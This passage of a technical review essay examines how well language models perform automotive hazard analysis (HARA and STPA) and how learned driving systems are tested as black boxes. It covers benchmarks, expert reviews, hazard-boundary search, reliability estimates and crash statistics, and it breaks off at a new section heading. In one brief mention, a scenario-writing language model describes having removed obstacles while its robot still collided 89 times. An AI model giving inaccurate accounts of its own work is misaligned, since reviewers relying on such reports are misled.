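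Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, compared the descriptions with the engineers' versions and scored them from 1 to 5. As a check, certified engineers scored 180 of the outputs, and their scores agreed well with the model's (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.95, depending on the criterion).

### Describing the hazardous event

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models generally describe hazardous events well but do much worse at the ratings. They also found that the descriptions often leave out important context such as bends, slippery surfaces or poor visibility. The scores support the favourable conclusion for the people at risk, where every model got at least 0.95 out of 1 with the shorter prompt. But no model scored above 0.20 for the hazardous event itself, meaning the chain of causes and the situation in which it happens. That is about 1.8 on the original five-point scale, assuming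 1 was rescaled to 0 and 5 to 1.

The benchmark may be partly at fault. In one published example, a car is travelling at 40 km/h on an urban road, 33 metres behind a slower one. The engineers wrote that the faster car unexpectedly generates drive force on a downhill road and hits the car ahead. The model described a straight road and left out the distance. The missing distance justified a lower score, and the scenario doesn't say that the road was straight. But the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope either, so the model could not have inferred one from it.

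The low score therefore shows that the models' descriptions differ from those of the engineers, who may have known more about each situation. It doesn't measure how many of the models' descriptions would mislead someone doing the next step.

### Ratings and integrity levels

For the ratings, Wu and colleagues mainly report macro-F1, which scores each level separately and averages the scores with equal weight. Missed cases and false positives both lower a level's score, so a model can't do well by always giving the most common answer. For example, if 60% of the events needed only ordinary quality management and the rest were at levels A to C, a model that always answered "quality management" would be right 60% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.19.

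Wu and colleagues wrote a small program that rates severity and controllability by rules of thumb. It rates severity as S3 for any pedestrian or cyclist, and otherwise by the difference in speed. It rates controllability as C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within the safe distance, and as C0 otherwise. They compared the program with nine models, each given two prompts, for a total of 18 combinations.

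| Rating | Rules of thumb (macro-F1) | Best language model (macro-F1) | Combinations that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
| Integrity level | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

The rules can't rate controllability as C1 or C3, but they still beat most of the models at rating it. GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for the integrity level, but it matched the engineers' level in only 41.5% of cases.

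Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the most dangerous kind of error more common. With the shorter prompt, the nine models together rated 14.9% of the events that engineers had placed at levels A to C as needing only quality management. With written reasoning, the share rose to 41.0%. For level C, the highest in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Yet the highest accuracy of any combination, 53.3%, also came from a model that wrote out its reasoning. A manufacturer that chose a model by accuracy alone could end up with one that underrates too many serious events.

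Models also rate hazards too high. In another published example, a car is slowing from 40 km/h at a junction while someone crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated controllability C1, which gives level B, and the model rated it C3, which gives level D. The engineers' rating is reasonable for a car with an alert driver. At 40 km/h, the car needs about nine metres to stop under hard braking, so the driver has roughly two seconds to react, or somewhat less if the unwanted drive force pushes the car forward. C3 could well be right for a car with no driver.

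The reference ratings depend on judgement, as in any HARA. Two engineers reviewed every case in SAFARI and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Agreement was easier because the two had trained on the same definitions and were checking existing entries rather than writing their own. No engineer from outside the projects took the test, so the models' poor scores can't be compared with what such an engineer would get with the same information. The nine models tested are also older than the strongest current ones.

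Better records would help both manual and automated analysis. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that engineers store each controllability rating with its supporting evidence, such as fault-injection tests and studies with human observers. A reviewer could then trace the rating to that evidence, and a benchmark could rely on firmer evidence than the opinions of workshop participants.

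### Which hazards the models find

A test of hazard finding has to start earlier, with a description of the function and no list of malfunctions. *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, built with Volvo Cars, that starts this way. GPT-4 receives the description and works through the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in small steps, from malfunctions and driving scenarios to safety goals, without human help between steps.

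They tried it on a function that swerves to avoid a collision, which they chose because of an earlier test. When they asked GPT-4 about this function and automatic emergency braking without describing either, its hazards were sensible only for emergency braking, about which far more has been published. A trial on a textbook system may therefore measure what the model reproduces from its training data.

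Nine safety experts from three companies, each with at least five years' experience, reviewed 20 of the hazardous events without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They made 71 comments, some outside the scope of the study. One expert noticed that a truck "approaching from the left" was described as a stationary object in the explanation of the severity rating. Another asked why an event was rated only S2 when the car could have been going 130 km/h.

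The experts also answered a ten-question checklist about the analysis. One of its best scores was for having a safety goal for every event with possible injuries, but an ordinary script ensured this, not GPT-4. The experts disagreed on whether the analysis included all the relevant events, and two gave it the lowest possible score. They could not easily judge this, because GPT-4 had picked the 20 events from a much larger set. The experts also did not review a human-written HARA under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether 71 comments is a lot.

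In a second trial, four engineers at a car company tried an improved version on an unpublished function for which their team had already done a HARA. They found the safety goals well structured, though some were irrelevant and others didn't fully cover the hazard. Nouri and colleagues describe the output as comparable to human work but give no counts. The engineers supplied the malfunctions and scenarios, so the trial tested how well the model writes safety goals, not whether it finds hazards.

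*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results for STPA. People define the losses and hazards and draw the control loops, and GPT-4o fills in the rest. The test system was an aircraft's wheel brakes, an example from the standard STPA handbook. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They judged 49 of 50 loss scenarios, which describe how a hazard could come about, to be correct and useful.

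The second figure is hard to believe. The prompt included the handbook's example hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concern these. One describes a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data, which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. The annotators still marked all 22 as correct and useful. If those 22 were not counted as useful, the result would be 27 out of 50. Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that a scenario can be valid without involving the brakes. They also acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen the handbook in training.

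All these reviewers judged what the model had written. Nobody counted the hazards that a good team would have found and the model missed, although that number matters more for a safety argument.

A longer list can also make the ratings less accurate. One of Nouri's experts warned that very detailed scenarios could artificially lower the exposure rating. Suppose a car spends 4% of its time in a situation where a failure would be fatal and nobody could prevent it. The ratings are S3, E3 and C3, which give level C. If a model splits the situation into five variants, each taking 0.8% of the time, every variant drops to E2 and level B, so the safety requirements become less strict even though the danger is the same.

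### Consistency from one run to the next

Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* notes that simply asking a chatbot for a list of hazards often produces output that has no consistent structure and is hard to trace. Nouri's system had a similar problem because it wrote each safety goal in a separate conversation. The same requirement appeared repeatedly in different words, so a later version had to search for duplicates.

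*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by using an ordinary program, rather than the model, to structure the analysis. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control loops. The program then creates four slots for every command in the loops, one for each way a command can be unsafe under STPA. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip one unnoticed. Further checks flag unverified references to standards and vague words such as "adequate". Tetteh and colleagues also ran the tool on a description of itself to find out which rules such a tool needs.

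Five models were tested on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. When the analyses were repeated with different random seeds for four of the models, the number of unsafe control actions listed usually varied by 12% or less. The number differed much more between models, from an average of 45 per system for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Both had filled in every slot. The lists differ in length because the model also draws the control loops, which determine how many slots there are. A list of 183 entries needs at least 46 commands, whereas 45 entries can come from as few as 12. If the model leaves the command to release the brakes out of its diagram, the program creates no slots for it, and the finished table still looks complete. A slot can also be filled badly. When one model's answers broke off in the middle, the tool recorded eight slots as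 "not applicable", with a note in its log. A reviewer who read only the table could mistake these entries for considered judgements.

The count can be stable while the analysis varies, and even a stable analysis can be wrong. Tetteh and colleagues scored the output with a keyword scanner, their own marking scheme and a language model. The scanner and the language model agreed only moderately (kappa 0.39). No safety engineers judged the results, and Tetteh and colleagues call such a review the most important validation still missing.

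### Effort, before and after the draft

The models' main advantage is speed. Nouri's system finished its HARA in less than a day, not counting review, while a team needs workshops and several rounds of corrections. Automation can save even more time in STPA because its tables grow so quickly. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Model fees are also low, totaling tens of dollars for all of Tetteh's experiments.

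Engineers still have to check what the model generates. At five minutes per entry, an engineer would need about 15 hours to check 183 unsafe control actions, and under four hours for 45. A more thorough model therefore takes more of the engineer's time. Nouri and colleagues considered letting the model discard irrelevant safety goals, but decided against it because the model might also discard good ones. One of the engineers in the second trial said that too many suggestions were better than too few.

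Some of the extra reading is useful. The improved version of Nouri's system suggests four safety goals for each hazardous event: prevent the malfunction, keep the car out of the situation, make the event easier to control, or make the harm less severe. Engineers in a hurry might write down only the first. If the pedestrian detector is unreliable, for instance, the second kind of goal would exclude busy shopping streets from the operational design domain. None of these trials timed the review or a team doing the same analysis by hand, so the net time saving is unknown. Nouri and colleagues considered expert review crucial when they first described the system in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (2024).

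### What engineers can do that the programs haven't done

The strongest argument for manual analysis is that engineers can change the method when it doesn't suit the system. Every program above is limited to the questions already in HARA or STPA, but several recent manual analyses began because researchers decided that those questions left something out.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* applies an approach called RAISE to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator and follows instructions in ordinary language. If a passenger told such a car to reverse while someone was standing behind it, the car would cause harm by obeying. A list of broken functions could easily omit this hazard. The researchers made "reject dangerous instructions" one of SimLingo's five functions, then considered what happens when each function fails in nine driving situations, such as overtaking,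 changing lanes and reversing.

They also added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. HARA doesn't normally include these, but they matter because a car could pass every test of rejecting dangerous instructions by rejecting every instruction, including a request to pull over when a passenger feels ill.

STPA usually looks at the commands a system gives on the road. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also treats the developers' decisions as commands that can be unsafe, from choosing training scenarios to setting the validation criteria. It lists 14 examples for a motorway driving function, 11 of which occur before the car is on the road. In one, the developers leave out the complicated traffic where vehicles join and leave the motorway. In another, the training rewards fast cruising too much and safe merging too little.

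They trace the causes into the model as well. If it predicts lane changes badly, the reason could be too few training examples, a network too simple to detect the early signs, delays between modules, or a training objective that gives lane changes too little weight. An engineer can act on each of these, but not on "the model made a wrong prediction". But the method needs a model with separate modules for perception, navigation and planning. It would have much less structure to analyse in a single network that turns camera images directly into steering.

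Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, start from five known weaknesses of neural networks: they generalise badly, need a lot of computing power, are hard to explain, produce physically impossible results and are easily thrown off by small changes to the input. For each, they carry out a HARA and a security analysis side by side. For example, a network that fails on small changes may miss a car by accident, but an attacker could also put a sticker on the car that makes the network see an empty road. If separate teams handled safety and security, each might analyse only one of these cases.

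These are good examples of what people can contribute, but the researchers judged their own work. Kou and colleagues say that conventional STPA would have missed most of their examples, but they didn't test this by giving the system to a second team. No one has shown that a language model couldn't have produced the same examples, either. If asked what could go wrong in a car that obeys its passengers, a current model would very probably mention dangerous instructions. A person would still have to ask the question and decide that the answer belonged in the safety case.

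Manual analyses also contain the kinds of mistake that reviewers find in generated ones. Kou and colleagues analyse a motorway function, but they introduce their hazard table as one for an urban function, and the table includes failing to respond to traffic signals. In the table by Pavlitska and colleagues, impossible detections get a controllability rating of C2 because the driver may regain control, while manipulated inputs get a C3 because highly automated cars have no driver to fall back on. Each rating is reasonable alone, but the two are based on different assumptions about whether a driver can take over. The models in SAFARI also did worst on controllability.

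### One function analysed both ways

The Baidu Apollo safety case described earlier includes a function that gives each obstacle a priority. The researchers considered one malfunction, assigning the wrong priority. A fuller analysis would use guidewords, which are standard prompts for ways a function can fail. Suppose the priority can be "high", "normal" or "ignore", and the planner leaves no space for ignored obstacles.

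| Guideword | Malfunction | Hazardous event |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A new obstacle gets no priority | The car doesn't slow down for a child who has just stepped off the kerb |
| Commission | A harmless object gets "high" | The car brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind hits it |
| Too low | A cyclist gets "ignore" | The car turns across the cyclist's path |
| Too late | A pedestrian gets "high" only once they are in the lane | The car brakes but can't stop in time |
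| Too long | A pedestrian who was walking away keeps "ignore" after turning back | The car drives on as they cross |

An engineer can produce this table in an hour and explain why each row is there. The last two rows cover timing errors, which the word "wrongly" tends to hide.

A language model could add situations that the guidewords don't suggest. Thirty children leaving a school might all be given "high" priority, and the extra computation might delay the prediction for each of them. Two cyclists riding close together might swap priorities when the tracking software confuses them. A person in a wheelchair might be grouped with the van beside them and be given the van's "ignore" priority. People in a good workshop might think of these too, but the model would produce dozens within a minute, and the engineers would have to work out which can happen in this car.

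Neither list describes how the trained predictor behaves. It might give a low priority to people standing behind an open car boot because they hardly ever moved in the training data. An analyst could guess this, but could also guess many other things, and only recordings from the road or a simulator would show which guess was right. The exposure ratings also need driving data, because reasoning alone cannot establish how often cyclists ride in pairs.

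*Accelerating the Design Phase* (Nouri, 2024) describes an accident that shows how specific such failures can be. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and pushed them into the lane of a robotaxi. The robotaxi had detected both and predicted that they might collide, but not that either would enter its lane. After they collided, it classified the pedestrian as an unknown object. It ran the pedestrian over, wrongly located them at its side, and then moved forward and dragged them instead of stopping where it was. The investigation found no hardware or software failure.

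A workshop or a language model could have listed "a pedestrian falls into the lane" beforehand. Either would have been much less likely to list the whole sequence, in which the car stops classifying the person as a person and then estimates their position incorrectly.

### No complete list to score against

Calculating the share of hazards that a model finds requires a complete list of them, which manual analysis can't provide. One of Nouri's experts complained that he couldn't tell whether the generated scenarios were complete and asked if the approach had been systematic. When he learned that an AI had written them and was asked for a remedy, he said that finding scenarios is "more like a craft" and that no systematic way exists yet, so his complaint would also apply to his own team's work.

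Even textbook hazard analyses have gaps. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o identify which hazards could lead to which losses in five examples from the STPA handbook, and compared its answers with the handbook's. For a radiotherapy machine, half of the links GPT-4o proposed were not in the handbook. At least one of them was clearly correct, because it linked exposing a bystander to radiation with injury to a bystander, but a program scoring against the handbook would have counted it as an error.

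Accident and incident reports could provide a partial list of hazards written by neither the engineers nor the language model being compared. Researchers could take a driving function that has been on the road for some years and give its original design documents to a team of engineers and, separately, to a language model. They would then check which hazards from the later reports each had listed, and how many other entries a reviewer would have to read to find them. The engineers would need to be unfamiliar with the incidents, and the model's training data would have to end before the reports came out. Rare hazards that haven't yet hurt anyone would be missing from the list.

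## The case for black-box analysis of learned driving models

A hazard analysis lists errors a driving model might make, but engineers have to run the model to find out which errors it actually makes. In black-box analysis, they give the model inputs, record its outputs and watch what the car does, without examining the model's weights or internal activity.

Companies that build a vehicle around another firm's learned component often can't see its training data or internals, as Sharifi (2024) points out in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, so they have to test it as a black box. Even with access, the alternatives have limits. Some methods use a network's weights to prove mathematically that a controller stays within safe limits, but Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, consider them too inefficient for anything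 as large as a driving system. A black-box test works on any type of model and can measure the most important outcome, whether the car hits something.

### Three aims

Whether black-box analysis is feasible depends on what the engineers want from it. They may have any of three aims:

- finding failures, where a single crash in a simulator counts as success
- estimating how often failures occur, which requires knowing how common each tested situation is on the road
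- showing that no unacceptable failure remains, which requires an argument about every situation in the operational design domain, including those nobody tested.

Suppose testers pick 10,000 difficult images and a pedestrian detector fails on 500 of them. They have found many failures, but the 5% doesn't estimate how often the detector fails on the road, because they chose the images for their difficulty. If they then draw 10,000 images at random from ordinary driving and see no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the detector fails on fewer than about 0.03% of such images, but not that it never fails.

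Each method serves a different aim and can support a different claim in a safety argument.

| Method | Aim | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Generated scenarios and planner tests | Finding failures | The team searched for failures of this kind and dealt with those it found |
| Search for a hazard boundary | Finding failures | The runtime monitor covers the dangerous detector errors that the search found |
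| Cell-based reliability model | Estimating frequency | The detector is wrong on at most a stated share of inputs |
| Accelerated testing | Estimating frequency | The car crashes in at most a stated share of encounters |
| Surrogate model | Estimating frequency within one scenario | The car avoids a collision in at least 99% of the variants of this scenario |
| Fleet crash statistics | Estimating frequency for the whole car | The car crashes less often than human drivers |

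No method in the table achieves the third aim. *GAS* (2022), which presents its own surrogate-model method, says that proving a vehicle will never violate a safety property is impossible or impractical, and that developers instead try to show safety "with high probability". Defenders of black-box analysis can reply that society doesn't demand such proof of human drivers.

Achieving the first aim may do little to achieve the second. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers who ignore how people will use a system may use their budget to find failures that almost never occur in practice.

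### Generated scenarios and planner tests in 2026

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) automates the search for failures and runs entirely on one laptop. One language model writes test scenarios, a second criticises them, and a simulator runs each scenario 50 times. If the system under test does badly, the first model writes similar scenarios; otherwise it writes different ones.

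Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. They compared 512 generated scenarios with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot completed its task in about 80% of the random runs and less often in the generated ones. It scored higher in most of the generated scenarios than in the random ones, and the extra failures came from a minority of very hard layouts. That is a reasonable result for a search for rare cases, although a room with stationary obstacles is much simpler than traffic.

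The results go directly into a GSN safety argument, filling the solution boxes for the test scores, the collision log, the edge cases and the hazards discovered. Hodge and colleagues also want to use the language model's descriptions of the scenarios to identify what triggers a failure. Someone should check these descriptions first, because in one of the three worst scenarios, the model had removed obstacles near the start to reduce crashes, according to the description, but the robot collided with obstacles 89 times in 50 runs.

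*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner of Baidu Apollo, the driving system whose trajectory predictor featured in the safety-case trial described earlier. The test program combines the planner's driving situations, such as turning right at a traffic light, with the manoeuvres of other vehicles. It counts a run as hazardous if the car crashes, gets stuck or fails to complete its route. It then varies the most promising runs. In 20,635 tests it found 520 hazardous behaviours, which Kim and colleagues traced to 15 root causes. They patched four of these causes, and the resulting problems disappeared.

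The 520 cases are 2.5% of the tests, but this is not an estimate of how often Apollo fails, because the testing program was searching for failures. The study is also only partly black-box. Kim and colleagues argue that treating the system as a black box produces many redundant tests, and they read the planner's code to find out which situations can follow one another. They could learn this from the code because engineers wrote the planner as a hierarchy of named situations, stages and tasks, which a single neural network would not have.

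### MLCSHE: searching for the hazard boundary

A detector's mistake is not always dangerous. If it mistakes an animal on the road for a pedestrian, the car still stops. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents MLCSHE, a method that looks for the point at which mistakes become dangerous. It searches for combinations of a traffic scenario and a detector output that lie on the border between safe and unsafe driving.

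The search generates artificial detector output, for example a pedestrian who appears on the left after three seconds and moves to the right, and feeds it to the rest of the driving system in the simulator. Because the search doesn't use a trained detector, engineers can retrain or replace the detector without repeating it. They would have to repeat the search after changing the planner, because the planner determines which errors the car can tolerate.

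MLCSHE borrows its procedure from evolution:

1. It creates ten random scenarios, which differ in things like the road, the weather and the number of pedestrians, and separately ten random detector outputs.
2. It combines scenarios with outputs, simulates each pair and records whether the car violates the safety requirement.
3. It scores each pair by how close it seems to be to the boundary. Each scenario and each output then receives the best score of any pair it belonged to.
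4. It mixes and randomly alters the better scenarios to produce new ones, does the same with the outputs, and returns to step 2. A few good and varied members of each population stay on as partners for the newcomers.

Keeping two populations makes the search easier because MLCSHE can improve the 7 scenario variables and the 22 output variables separately while still evaluating each scenario and output as a pair.

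The boundary is probabilistic because the simulator moves pedestrians at random, and nearly identical inputs can end differently. Sharifi and colleagues place it where 10% of similar pairs are unsafe. To score a pair, the program takes the similar pairs it has already simulated, calculates a confidence interval for the unsafe share, and measures the distance from 10% to the farther end of the interval. It divides this distance by 0.9 to keep scores between 0 and 1, and lower scores are better. For example, if 20 of 200 similar pairs were unsafe, the 95% interval would run from about 6.6% to 14.9%, and the score would be 0.049/0.9, or about 0.05.

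### How well the search worked

Sharifi and colleagues tested MLCSHE on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The car had to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front. They compared MLCSHE with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves whole pairs in a single population. Each method had a budget of about 1,300 simulations, each taking roughly five minutes, and was run ten times. The table gives the average number of clearly different boundary pairs each method found at different score thresholds.

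| Score below | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

MLCSHE found about three times as many pairs as the genetic algorithm at 0.10 and 0.20, but none at 0.03. Reaching a very low score requires hundreds of simulations of similar pairs. The genetic algorithm concentrates its search on a few areas, while MLCSHE searches more widely. A wider search is more useful for a monitor that has to recognise many kinds of danger.

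The bottom row overstates what the methods found, because a pair with ten similar pairs, all of them safe, scores 0.197 and still counts as close to the boundary. This can't happen in the 0.10 row, so that row is the better guide. The comparison may also favour MLCSHE a little, because Sharifi and colleagues tuned its settings on two benchmark problems and took the genetic algorithm's settings from the literature.

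These results serve only the first aim. The search finds which detector errors would be dangerous, but not how often a real detector makes them. It also allows at most two detected objects at a time, moving in straight lines across the image, so it doesn't cover detections that flicker on and off.

### From the boundary to a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor could store the boundary pairs and compare them with what is happening on the road. Suppose the stored pairs include a junction at dusk where the detector stops detecting a car after three seconds, and the vehicle came too close in 4 of 20 similar simulations (20%, above the 10% limit). If the real vehicle approached a junction at dusk and its detector's recent output followed the same pattern, the monitor would slow the vehicle down or pull it over. The monitor would get the time of day, weather and road layout from other sources, so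 it would still have that information if the detector failed.

A stored pair describes a sequence of detector output lasting several seconds. A monitor would have to recognise the danger from the beginning of the sequence, because it would react too late if it waited for the rest. Sharifi and colleagues left building such a monitor to future work.

Sharifi's thesis presents another monitor that needs no access to the inside of the learned component. It tracks the component's outputs and the surroundings, and uses a neural network to forecast a safety measure, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane. If the forecast crosses a limit, the car can react in advance. Sharifi tried several forecasting networks on a simulated car and a simulated aircraft on a taxiway, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted violations best.

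### A reliability estimate from many small cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, address the second aim. They divide all possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the classifier fails in each, and weight the results by how often each cell occurs in use:

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here λ is the probability that the classifier misclassifies the next input, λᵢ is the probability of an error on an input from cell i, and Opᵢ is the probability that an input comes from cell i. The Opᵢ make up the operational profile, a description of how people will use the system.

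An invented pedestrian detector with only three cells shows how this works.

| Cell | Share of use | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Dusk | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Night with oncoming headlights | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
| All inputs | 1.00 | | 0.0038 |

The detector misses 0.38% of pedestrians, and more than half of these misses come from the rarest cell. If the operator adds night routes, so that this cell makes up 5% of use and daylight 86%, the miss rate rises to about 1.2% even though the detector has not changed. A safety argument that cites the formula therefore has to state the operational profile, and a change of routes is a reason to recalculate the miss rate.

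Real cells are far smaller than "dusk", because every input in a cell must have the same correct answer. This lets engineers take one labelled image, generate many slight variations of it, and check the classifier's answers without labelling each variation by hand.

Zhao and colleagues first tried this on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The classifier was wrong on 1.8% of the test points, and the method estimated an error probability of 0.49%. They give an upper confidence limit of 0.49%, which looks too low, since their formula and reported variance give 0.88%. Either they forgot to take the square root of the variance, or the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations.

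Images are much harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and dividing each into only ten steps would produce 10³⁰⁷² cells. For a standard set of such pictures, Zhao and colleagues used a network to compress each one to 16 numbers, then tested the 23,000 most common cells. At nearly seven seconds per cell, this takes about 43 hours. The estimated error was 23%, compared with 8.5% on the ordinary test set, because the classifier often failed on slight variations of pictures it had recognised.

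The method's least convincing step is to treat the classifier's most frequent answer as correct in cells for which nobody has collected data. If the classifier consistently mistakes a person in an unusual costume for a signpost, the method records these answers as correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and suggest having people label the worst regions, but someone would first have to find those regions.

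*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method and fits it into a complete safety argument. The paper starts with a limit for the whole system and uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, to work out what each component has to achieve. Suppose a car may hit a pedestrian in at most one in a million encounters, and this happens only if the camera detector and a backup radar both miss the person. If the radar misses one person in a thousand, the detector may also miss one in a thousand. The cell model would provide the evidence that the detector meets that figure. Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if the sensors fail independently, which is doubtful in heavy rain. The paper demonstrates the approach mainly on a simulated underwater vehicle.

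### Concentrating on rare dangerous moments

Most driving is uneventful, so a test that copies ordinary traffic wastes most of its time. Accelerated testing makes dangerous moments more common, then adjusts the results to account for this.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the automated car crashes in 2% of these cases. The true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.02, or two per million encounters. Testers program the simulator so that one car in ten cuts in. This makes cut-ins 1,000 times more common, so they count each crash as a thousandth of a crash. After 10,000 simulated encounters they see about 20 crashes, which count as 0.02, and 0.02/10,000 gives the correct rate of two per million. Ordinary testing would need ten million encounters to produce as many crashes.

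The difficulty is deciding which moments to make more common. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) addressed this by training the surrounding cars with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Crashes are so rare that the program gets almost no useful feedback, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and kept the critical ones. They report that the trained traffic speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, and they tried it with a real car on test tracks where the other traffic was simulated. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) also uses dense reinforcement learning to create test environments, and *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the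 technique as a way to actively expose failures.

Accelerated testing therefore serves the first two aims at once, as long as the testers have identified the right dangers. In the example, a crash without a cut-in would count for slightly more than one full crash, and a single such crash would raise the estimate from two per million to more than 100 per million. If the car has a rare weakness in traffic that looks harmless, the estimate will be far too low until such a crash occurs.

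### A surrogate model with a statistical guarantee

Li and colleagues come closer to a proof, but only for one narrowly defined scenario at a time. They describe a scenario with adjustable values, such as the speed of the car ahead, how hard it brakes, the initial distance and the fog density. For each combination of values, the simulator returns the smallest gap between the two vehicles. They train a small neural network, the surrogate, to predict that gap, because verification tools can handle the surrogate but not the driving system itself.

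The guarantee depends on the surrogate's largest error, λ*, in K randomly chosen simulations. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in the cell model.) With confidence 1 − η, the surrogate is off by more than λ* in at most a share ε of all cases, if

ε ≥ (2/K) · (ln(1/η) + 1)

For ε = 1% and 99.9% confidence, K must be at least 1,582. The verification tool then checks whether the predicted gap minus λ* stays above the safety limit for every combination of values. If it does, the driving system keeps a safe gap in at least 99% of cases, with 99.9% confidence.

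The team applied this to LAV, a learned driving system that ranked third on a public CARLA leaderboard, in five scenarios with two variants each. The required gap was only ten centimetres. LAV passed three of the ten variants: one with a braking car ahead and both with a pedestrian walking in front of the car. It failed every variant in which someone crossed its path or cut in.

A failed check doesn't always mean the car is dangerous. In the other emergency-braking variant, the surrogate's counterexample still had a gap of 5.5 metres, but λ* was 6.9 metres, so the tool couldn't rule out a collision. For failed checks, Li and colleagues divide the range of values into a grid and show where the predicted gap is smallest, which helps developers decide what to fix.

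The method also exposed a defect by accident. In some runs λ* was suspiciously large, and the recordings showed that LAV sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for no reason. This happened in 26 of 3,000 runs of the red-light scenario and in one run of a pedestrian scenario. Li and colleagues retrained the surrogate without these runs, so the guarantee for that pedestrian scenario applies only to LAV without the defect. A safety case would have to include this limitation, because a car that stops at random can cause a rear-end crash.

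A 99% guarantee is weak for emergency braking, since it allows a collision in one of every hundred cases. The percentage also applies to combinations drawn at random from the chosen ranges, where thick fog may be as common as clear weather. Raising the guarantee to one failure in a million would take about 16 million simulations for each scenario. Still, the guarantee is explicit, has stated limits, and uses arithmetic an assessor can check, which is more than most of the safety arguments described earlier offer for their learned components.

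### Crash rates from driverless fleets

Crash records from cars in service do not depend on a simulator. They cover the whole vehicle, including interactions between components that no one thought to test. An analyst needs only the number of crashes, the distance driven and a fair comparison with human drivers.

Kim and colleagues cite 392 crashes of cars with automated driving systems, reported to the US road-safety agency NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2022. Without the distance driven, nobody can tell whether that is many. The figure also seems to be for driver-assistance systems, which a person has to supervise. NHTSA's summary for that period lists 392 crashes for those systems and 130 for automated driving systems.

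In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compared the company's crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The data covered 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025. The researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it has to report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check part of the data.

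Such a comparison involves few serious crashes. Suppose the fleet had two and human drivers would have had 13 over the same distance, a reduction of 85%. Two crashes are compatible with a long-run average from about 0.2 to 7.2, so the true reduction could be between roughly 45% and 98%. Even 45% would be a large improvement, and an analyst can calculate it without knowing the model's weights. Proving that the rate of deaths is very low takes far more miles.

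A manufacturer can collect these records only once its cars are on the road, so its first safety case has to rely on simulations and track tests, and on an argument that their results carry over to real traffic.

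## The case against relying on black-box analysis in complex traffic

In its first safety case, a manufacturer has to predict how a car will behave on roads where it has hardly driven. Critics of black-box analysis doubt that inputs and outputs alone can support such a prediction in busy traffic. They argue that testers can't drive far enough or try enough kinds of scene, that simulated scenes differ from real ones, and that a good test score is not a safety claim.

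### The distance needed to rule out a death rate

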